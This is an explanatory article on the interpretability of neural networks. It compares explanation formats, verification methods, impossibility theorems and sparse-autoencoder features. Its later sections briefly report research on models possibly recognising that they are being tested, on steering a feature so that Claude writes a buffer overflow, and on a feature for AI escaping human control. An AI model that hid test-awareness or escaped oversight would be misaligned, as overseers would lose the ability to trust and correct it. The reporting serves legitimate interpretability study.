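# Expressiveness and verifiability in explanations of neural networks

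## What explanations claim and how a claim can be checked

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An explanation of a network is an account, for human readers, of what the network computes or why it produced a particular output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that produces these explanations, have developed formats ranging from a score for each input word to paragraphs of plain English about the network's state at one moment. The formats differ in expressiveness, which is the range of claims about a network that people can make in them. They also differ in how well people can test those claims, and claims in more expressive formats are usually harder to test.

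### Layers, activations and outputs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which performs arithmetic on the previous layer's result. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers at one layer and one position for a given input. If x is the input, fₗ is the arithmetic of layer l and aₗ is the activation it produces, then a₀ = x and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last layer's activation is the output. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

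Anyone who has the model's files can print every activation, but one activation in a large model is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. An explanation has to connect those numbers to something a person can understand.

### One couplet in four formats

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Each of the main explanation formats allows a different kind of answer to why the second line ended in "rabbit".

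An attribution gives each input feature, here each token, a score for how much it mattered to the output. For the couplet, we would expect high scores on "carrot" and "grab it" and a low score on "saw". Because the scores only relate inputs to outputs, they could be the same whether the network selected "rabbit" before it began the second line or only when it reached the last word. The same is true of a stricter kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features are.

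A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. They interpret an activation that points further along this direction as a stronger presence of the concept. A vector for "rabbit" therefore lets them claim that the concept is present at a particular place in the network and at a particular point in its processing. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of this kind using features, which are learned units that often correspond to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

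Finding a concept in a network does not show where it came from or whether anything later in the network uses it. Showing that requires a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that is claimed to produce a particular behaviour. In the circuit for the couplet, features for the sound of "it" activate features for rhymes on that sound. These activate the candidates "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the candidates promote the word "rabbit" at the end of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues first found this circuit in a replacement model, a more readable substitute that they had trained to imitate the original, so the circuit began as a hypothesis about Claude.

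Free text can express anything that English can, including purposes, reasons, generalisations and denials. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) ran the same couplet through a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and described its activations with a natural language autoencoder. This is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. The description of the line break named "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. It also called the verse playful nonsense poetry building towards a joke, which a circuit diagram could express only if someone had found a component for jokes. The description also mentioned a header reading "Foolish poetry!", which was not in the prompt.

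### Kinds of check

The strongest check is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a claim holds for every input in a stated set. For the couplet, the set might contain every first line that differs from the original by one word, and the claim might be that the second line still ends in "rabbit". A proof would cover even the lines in the set that nobody had tried, but it would not show what happens for inputs outside the set.

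Causal verification means intervening on an internal state of the model and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switched on a "green" feature found in another poem. They made this edit at one token position at a time, and it shifted the probabilities of the final word only at the line break. If the network had selected its rhyme only when it reached the final word, an edit at the line break should have made no difference.

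A successful intervention supports less than people tend to conclude from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The paper gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing an activation makes the model refuse, researchers can conclude that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new tricks for getting around refusals. Contradictory explanations can also both appear valid, as happened when two research groups discussed in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposed conflicting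 mechanisms for the same model.

An easier check is to use the explanation, without changing the model, to predict behaviour that was not used to write it. If the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can count how often its decisions match the original model's. Otherwise, people can try to guess the output from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe both procedures in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, calling them fidelity and forward simulation. Researchers commonly test a feature's label in a similar way, by checking whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. But good predictions may reflect only a correlation. For example, a label may fit because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that drives both the feature and the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues also point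 to work in which automatically written labels scored well even on random structure.

Reconstruction is a weaker check than prediction, mainly because it doesn't test the model's behaviour. A second network tries to rebuild an activation from its explanation, and the explanation passes if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that success shows that the explanation contains enough information to recover the activation, but that the explanation could still be false about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nothing in their training objective requires the meaning of the text to be related to the activation.

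At the bottom is a reader's judgement that the explanation seems right.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reader's judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Training a text generator on human-written explanations will teach it to produce text that people find convincing, but does not ensure that the text reflects the model's computation.

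An explanation can help its users without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude comparison with the correct answers to the task, since an explanation must account for the model's mistakes as well.

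Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

### Why claims go unverified

Some claims cannot be checked because nobody has specified precisely what would have to happen inside the network for them to be true. "The model planned its rhyme" is such a claim until someone defines planning. Lindsey and colleagues in effect define it as representing candidate end words before the line begins and using them to compose the line, which experiments can test. This definition also narrows the claim, since a reader may have taken "planned" to imply intention, which no experiment on the couplet addressed. Joshi and colleagues recommend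 that researchers always name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed. Some claims of great interest have no agreed estimand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they cannot compare their readings of whether a model believes it is being tested with any ground truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable.

Other claims are precise but take too much computation or human effort to check. One example is the claim that no prompt of ten tokens will make a given model output a given word. Each prompt either does so or does not, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ such prompts, so nobody can try them all, and a proof has to deal with whole regions of inputs at once. Interventions are less demanding, but Šekrst and Geld judge that they do not scale either, because the circuit for each prompt took human effort,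 in addition to the resources needed to train the replacement model. Faster computers and better proof techniques may make claims like these checkable, but they will not help with claims that lack a truth condition.

### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg gave a short version of the argument that no improvement in method could produce a fully faithful explanation that people can understand. In their version, an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must disagree with the model on some inputs. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one task or region of inputs and low for another.

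Rao (2025) formalizes the idea in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g, from the same inputs to the same outputs, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to follow. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g on a fixed universal computer. Under the Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

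To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could be no greater than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

So the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it depends heavily on Rao's assumptions. The explanation must be able to replace the model completely, giving an output for every input, and its simplicity is measured by program length. Program length is a poor guide to what people can understand. A cryptographic hash function fits into a short program, for example, but no one can predict its outputs without running it. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so the theorem does not give the length that an explanation of a given network would need.

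It also guarantees only that the model and the explanation differ on at least one input. Rao's further theorem, about random functions that answer yes or no to strings of n bits, claims too much. It states that, with high probability, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers errs on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that stores 60 percent of the table and answers "no" everywhere else will err on only about a fifth. The proof's counting argument does work for explanations up to roughly 18 percent of the table's length, but trained networks are not random functions, and it is unknown how much of the result carries over to them.

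### The inputs that occur in use

Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest distance between f(x) and g(x) over all possible inputs, from expected error, the average distance over a distribution of inputs, typically the ones that occur in practice. The Complexity Gap Theorem concerns all possible inputs. Rao also states a lemma that any explanation simpler than the model must have some expected error, but this does not follow when certain inputs never occur. If a network follows a simple rule on every input it will ever receive and behaves intricately on other inputs, the rule is simpler than the network and has zero expected error.

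*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay in the newsletter Burden of Proof, illustrates this with a model that classifies retinal scans. The model may contain complicated interactions that only matter for combinations of measurements no human eye could produce. A simple explanation could then still be right about every scan a clinic will see. This in-use fidelity depends on the inputs staying as they were, so it can end with a new patient population, a new type of sensor, or an adversary who looks for inputs on which the explanation fails. Some users of a public chatbot deliberately search for unusual prompts, so the worst case can occur in ordinary use.

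Rao quantifies how much shorter an explanation can be when it only has to cover a restricted set of inputs. For functions that change smoothly, one can build an explanation by dividing the input space into small boxes and listing one output for each. To reach error δ in d dimensions, the list needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ entries. If the inputs in use lie on a surface of lower dimension, that lower number replaces d. With a δ of 0.1, and ignoring constants, a drop from 1,000 dimensions to 10 shortens the list from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries to ten billion, which is still far too many to read.

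Rao also concludes from the theorem about all possible inputs that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error all at once. This holds for worst-case error and yes-or-no outputs, since a single wrong answer counts as a full error. The conclusion is weaker as a general claim, because the bound in the proof is the smallest possible gap between a right output and a wrong one. That gap does not grow with the complexity of the model and is zero for outputs on a continuous scale.

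### Partial explanations

The theorem applies only to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. "At the line break, the network already represented 'rabbit'" describes one run. It doesn't specify an output for any other prompt, so it can't conflict with the model's output on any input. Even a statement about every input, such as "this model never outputs a telephone number", can be completely true and very short, because many different functions share that property.

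A newer impossibility result is limited in the same way. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation short enough to interpret, and complete faithfulness, which means that a fixed program could compute the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision. They show that, up to small terms, the model's average surprise at the correct outputs plus the average length of the explanation is at least the average complexity of the correct output given the input. If every input has one right answer and the model always gives it, the surprise is zero, and the explanation must be about as long as the shortest program that computes the answer from the input. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour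 that matter for the application. Their proof covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

Both results are about behaviour. Rao treats two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways as one function, so an explanation with zero error could still be unfaithful to the internal process. Suzuki and Wang note that their inequality extends to internal states if those states are counted as part of the output. The theorems prove that a short explanation of a complex model must leave something out. Neither result addresses how hard it is to check a claim, so they do not show that expressive claims must be hard to verify. That difficulty depends on the claim and on the methods available.

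How much verification an explanation needs depends on its use. The most demanding use under discussion is as evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An explanation of a network can support one of the narrower claims the argument depends on, but researchers disagree about how well verified the explanation must be.

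## Feature attributions: scores and provable subsets

Attributions are the least expressive of the formats, but for small networks researchers can prove some of them outright.

### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which researchers call saliency when they display it over an image. If f(x) is the network's score for one class, the saliency of input feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

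Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features. The value v(S) of a set of features S is the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, fix the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the average output moves when i's turn comes, and average over all orders. SHAP, the most popular attribution tool, estimates these values.

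Take a model that computes f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) on binary features, and consider the input (1,1,1), where the output is 1. Suppose that all eight possible inputs are equally likely. Five of them give an output of 1, so v of the empty set is 5/8. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees the output and raises the average to 1. Fixing only x₂ raises it to 3/4, since the output is then 0 only if x₁ and x₃ are both 0, and the same goes for x₃. Fixing any two features raises it to 1. Therefore:

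- φ₁ = 1/3 (1 − 5/8) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 5/24
- φ₂ = 1/3 (3/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 (1 − 1) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 2/24
- φ₃ = 2/24, by symmetry with x₂

The three values add up to 3/8, which is the gap between the actual output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

Saliency gives a different answer. To take a gradient we need a version of f that accepts fractions, such as x₁ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, which agrees with f on every binary input. At (1,1,1) all three of its partial derivatives are zero, because changing any one feature leaves the output at 1. This problem, known as saturation, motivated Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x̄ to the actual input:

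IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

With (0,0,0) as the reference, it scores the features 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### Sufficient reasons

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that matches x on S. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the irreducible ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. Logicians call these irreducible sets abductive explanations.

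The example has two irreducible sufficient reasons. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ and x₃ are, so {x₁} is sufficient. If x₂ = x₃ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₁ is, so {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient, and neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone. Only {x₁} is the smallest possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes irreducible sets from smallest ones, and the difference greatly affects how much computation it takes to find them.

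The Shapley values and the sufficient reasons are both exactly right. The Shapley values measure how far each feature moves the average output, so they depend on which inputs are likely. If x₁ were 1 in 90% of inputs, its Shapley value would fall to 1/24 and the other two would fall to 1/60 each. The sufficient reasons would stay the same, because they identify feature values that guarantee the output. They also show that x₂ and x₃ can guarantee it only together, which a reader couldn't infer from their scores of 2/24 each. But they contain no magnitudes, so they don't directly measure how much x₁ matters compared with x₂.

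Scores for individual words also miss combinations of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Scores for single tokens can mark "Rodney" as important, but scores for pairs of tokens can also express that the name in the claim matched the name in the evidence.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

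Researchers had often judged saliency methods for images by how sensible the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer back towards the input. A map that explains the trained network should change as its weights are replaced.

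Maps from the plain gradient changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, so people who only looked at the picture could easily have missed the change.

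Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the object that the trained network needed and produced different maps for a random network. Passing is weak evidence in any case, since it only shows that the scores depend on the weights in some way.

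### What scores reveal about nearby inputs

People often consult attributions to find out what would happen if one feature were different. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of scores cannot answer such questions in general. The family consists of all methods with two properties:

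- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a chosen set of reference inputs, the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Let p be the user's chance of being right when the output rises, and q the chance when it falls, each for the model on which the user does worst. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin.

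The case of a single feature shows why, because completeness then forces the score to equal f(x) minus the model's average output. If f(x) equals that average, the feature can score zero even though the output rises steeply at x. Changing the model's output far from x can give the average any value without affecting the model's behaviour near x. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near x and give the feature the same score. Neural networks can represent such pairs.

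This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions did better in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting which way to move a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, did better on some tabular datasets but not on images. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which can always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature.

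### Irrelevant features with large scores

Sufficient reasons provide a strict test of whether a feature matters to a prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature first.

Their example is a decision tree that outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At the input (0,0,0,0) the output is 0. The only irreducible sufficient reason is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. As long as these three are 0, x₁ doesn't affect the output. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each. Fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which its Shapley value reflects.

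Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, comparing scores by absolute value. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. This second failure was much rarer when counted per prediction, occurring in 1,664 of about a million cases.

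The reverse error also occurs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model of two binary features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At (1,1), x₁ alone guarantees the output but has a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant x₂ has 1/4. The paper also constructs continuous models with the same defect, so binary features are not the cause.

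The Shapley values in these examples are correct about the average output, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far when they conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. But the values do mislead people who take a score of zero to mean that the feature made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues quote, for example, a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

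Létoffé and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 if it is not. Irrelevant features then always score zero. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), the repaired scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The researchers compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP by measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the two agreed on the top five features. Average agreement was about 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For complex models, though, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its rankings are unproven.

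### Proving a sufficient reason for a network

To prove that a set of features is sufficient, researchers use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic step with a three-input toy network. At (0,1,1) the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, the verifier holds them at 1 and lets feature 1 take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the rest of the network gives scores of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2's lowest possible score is above class 1's highest, which proves that the network predicts class 2 for every value of feature 1.

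If the ranges overlap, the bounds may just be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, typically by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until it has a proof, finds an input that changes the prediction, or runs out of time.

To find an irreducible set, researchers start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, calling the verifier at each step. An image of 784 pixels can take 784 calls. Consecutive calls are almost identical, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out, so a verifier can save time by reusing earlier work. Bassan and colleagues instead merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original's outputs, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails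 on the smaller network, they restore some neurons and try again.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest networks here, with about 17 million parameters and 230,000 on-or-off neurons. These are still far smaller than a large language model. The table gives the average time per image and how much the pixels outside the explanation could change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

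| Work | Images | Time per image | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 2 minutes | 0.01 |
| Bassan and colleagues | Small colour photos | 20 minutes | 0.001 |
| Bassan and colleagues | Traffic signs | 2.8 hours | 0.01 |
| De Palma and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 74 minutes | 0.25 |
| De Palma and colleagues | Small colour photos | 1.8 hours | 0.06 |

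The last column shows a serious restriction. The definition allows the other pixels to take any value, but most of these proofs let them change by 1 percent or less, so the proofs would not cover a sticker on a traffic sign.

The explanations are also large. For images of digits, the sets that De Palma and colleagues found covered 457 of 784 pixels on average. The verifier confirmed that 207 of these could help change the prediction, and it ran out of time on the other 249. The whole set is provably sufficient, but nobody knows how many of the 249 it needs. These averages come from only three images, and the networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify.

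Faster methods choose a set of features by sampling, but the set is usually not sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked two of these methods, Anchors and SIS, on the same networks. Anchors took about a second per image, and its sets were sufficient for 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the photos. SIS produced sufficient sets less often on all three.

A proof can also cover a region of inputs with a more useful shape. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, presents space explanations. A space explanation is any condition on the input that guarantees the predicted class. In the paper's example, a small network takes three features between 0 and 4 and assigns the input (1,1,3) to class 1. An irreducible sufficient reason is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. A space explanation is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which covers far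 more inputs and shows that a higher x₁ can make up for a lower x₃.

The tool finds such conditions with a technique from logic called Craig interpolation. It first proves that the statement "the input is (1,1,3)" contradicts the statement "the network assigns the input to a class other than 1". It then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the input that still contradicts the second statement. The network therefore assigns every input that meets this condition to class 1.

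### How hard the problem is

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are for different kinds of model with binary inputs. For neural networks, checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete. A single counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient, but every known method for confirming that a set is sufficient takes exponential time in the worst case. The same check is fast for decision trees and single-layer networks.

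Deciding whether a network's prediction has a sufficient reason with at most k features is harder still. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains problems of the form "is there a set of features that keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take?" *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) extends this result to continuous inputs. Because the problem is so hard, researchers mostly settle for irreducible sets, which take only one check per feature to find.

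Exact Shapley values are no easier to compute. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs for which a network outputs 1 is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe this makes it harder than either problem above. Anyone with all the exact Shapley values for one prediction could add them up, work out the average output and from that obtain this count.

All of these results concern the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to verify, as the run times above show, but no future verifier is likely to be fast on every network.

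### Same function, different steps

As with the couplet, attributions cannot distinguish networks that reach the same outputs by different steps. Our example x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) is logically equivalent to (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃). One network could compute x₂ AND x₃ as an intermediate step, while another could compute the two ORs and never represent x₂ AND x₃. Both networks would have the same Shapley values and the same sufficient reasons.

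This limit also applies to goals and beliefs, and proving an attribution does not remove it. Suppose someone proved that a few words in a prompt guarantee that a model refuses a request. The proof would be equally valid whether the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful, because it represents the prompt as a test, or because it has memorised those words.

We could apply the same definitions inside the network by treating a layer's activation as the input. A verifier might then prove that 40 of the numbers in that activation determine the output. We would still need to know what those numbers represent to learn anything about the model's reasoning from the proof.

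## Concept vectors: testing a direction and testing its label

To interpret an activation, researchers usually look for directions instead of reading its numbers one by one. For an activation h and a vector w of the same length, the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it grows as h points further along w. If w is a concept vector, researchers read w·h as the strength of the concept at that point in the network. They can also replace h with h + αw mid-run and let the later layers continue. They call this steering, and the number α sets its strength.

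A concept vector is a list of numbers that people label with the name of a concept. The label can be wrong even when the vector's direction is useful.

### Finding a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier of activations. Researchers collect examples with and without a concept, record the activation h for each, and fit a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. A difference of means needs no fitting. Researchers subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

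Both methods pick up anything that separates the two groups of examples. Suppose activations had only two entries, where the first is 2 for code with a security flaw and 0 for safe code, and the second is 3 for C code and 0 for Python. If every flawed example is in C and every safe one is in Python, the averages are (2,3) and (0,0), and their difference is v = (2,3). Flawed C code then scores v·h = 13 and safe Python scores 0, so a threshold of 6.5 classifies every example correctly. But the same threshold would classify safe C code, which scores 9, as flawed and flawed Python, which scores 4, as safe. Testing on more flawed C code and safe Python would not reveal these errors.

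A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It computes a strength for each of a large number of features, fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ), and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The sum penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers using a probe choose a concept and then find a direction for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives them millions of directions, and they then have to work out what, if anything, each one stands for.

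### The "unsafe code" feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The activations came from halfway through the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

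Nobody can read through a million features, so the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. To find one for security flaws, they fitted a linear classifier to the features' strengths on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples, looking for features that separated the two groups. This led them to feature 570,621 in the smallest dictionary. It was active on security vulnerabilities, and they labelled it "unsafe code".

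They then steered Claude by clamping the feature, which means setting it to a fixed strength c and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This replaces the activation h with h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ. They set c to five times the highest strength they had observed and clamped the feature at every token while Claude wrote a short C program that copies a string. Normally, Claude reserved one byte more than the length of the string, because C needs a byte to mark where a string ends, and released the memory afterwards. With the feature clamped, Claude left out the extra byte, which creates a buffer overflow, and never released the memory.

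The feature was also active on images of people bypassing security measures, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. So the direction seems to represent something general, which would make "unsafe code" too narrow a label.

### Prediction, effect and meaning

People who hear about this feature may infer three things, each of which needs its own test: that the direction predicts vulnerable code, that pushing activations along it changes what the model writes, and that the direction represents "unsafe code" in the model.

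Testing a label's predictions requires new examples, including some, such as flawed Python and safe C, that separate flaws from the programming language. Researchers should count both false alarms and misses. Templeton and colleagues checked for false alarms on four simpler features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations of each feature from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that the label fits cleanly. The text consistently fitted the labels when the features were strongly active, but often fitted only loosely when they were weakly active. Misses were harder to measure because doing so requires an unbiased sample of all text about a concept, but they matter most to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm for dangerous behaviour.

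The buffer overflow is a single example, so testing the effect means steering on many prompts and comparing the results with the unmodified model and with pushes of the same size in other directions. The size of the push also matters. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the observed maximum the model produced nonsense. A push to five times the maximum therefore shows how the model responds to an activation it may never produce by itself. To find out whether the feature contributes to ordinary mistakes, one would set it to zero on prompts where the model normally writes vulnerable code and check whether the code improves.

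The label is the hardest to test, because researchers have to find cases where rival labels lead to different predictions. Templeton and colleagues did this for another feature, which was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, and settled on the label "code error". The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in directions written in English, so it was not a general feature for typing errors. It was active on a division by zero, so it was not limited to misspellings in code. When they clamped the feature high, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its fault.

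The buffer overflow fits both labels, because it is both an error and a security flaw. A program that runs without errors but stores passwords unencrypted would be a better test of "unsafe code".

Even an accurate label may leave out what people most want to know, which is how the model uses the feature. The "unsafe code" feature might be active because the model is about to write a vulnerability or because it is about to warn the user of one. Templeton and colleagues found that asking the model about itself activated a feature for AI escaping human control, but they cautioned that this did not imply malicious goals. A model could use such a feature to explain that it is harmless. To find out how the model is using a feature, researchers have to trace what the later layers do with it.

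### Scores for automatic labels

A dictionary with millions of features needs millions of labels, so researchers have language models write them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2. The labelling model takes passages in which a neuron was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A simulator then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of new text. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

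Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers now often use fuzzing, a test that needs less. They mark certain tokens in a set of passages, and a judge model uses the label to identify the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

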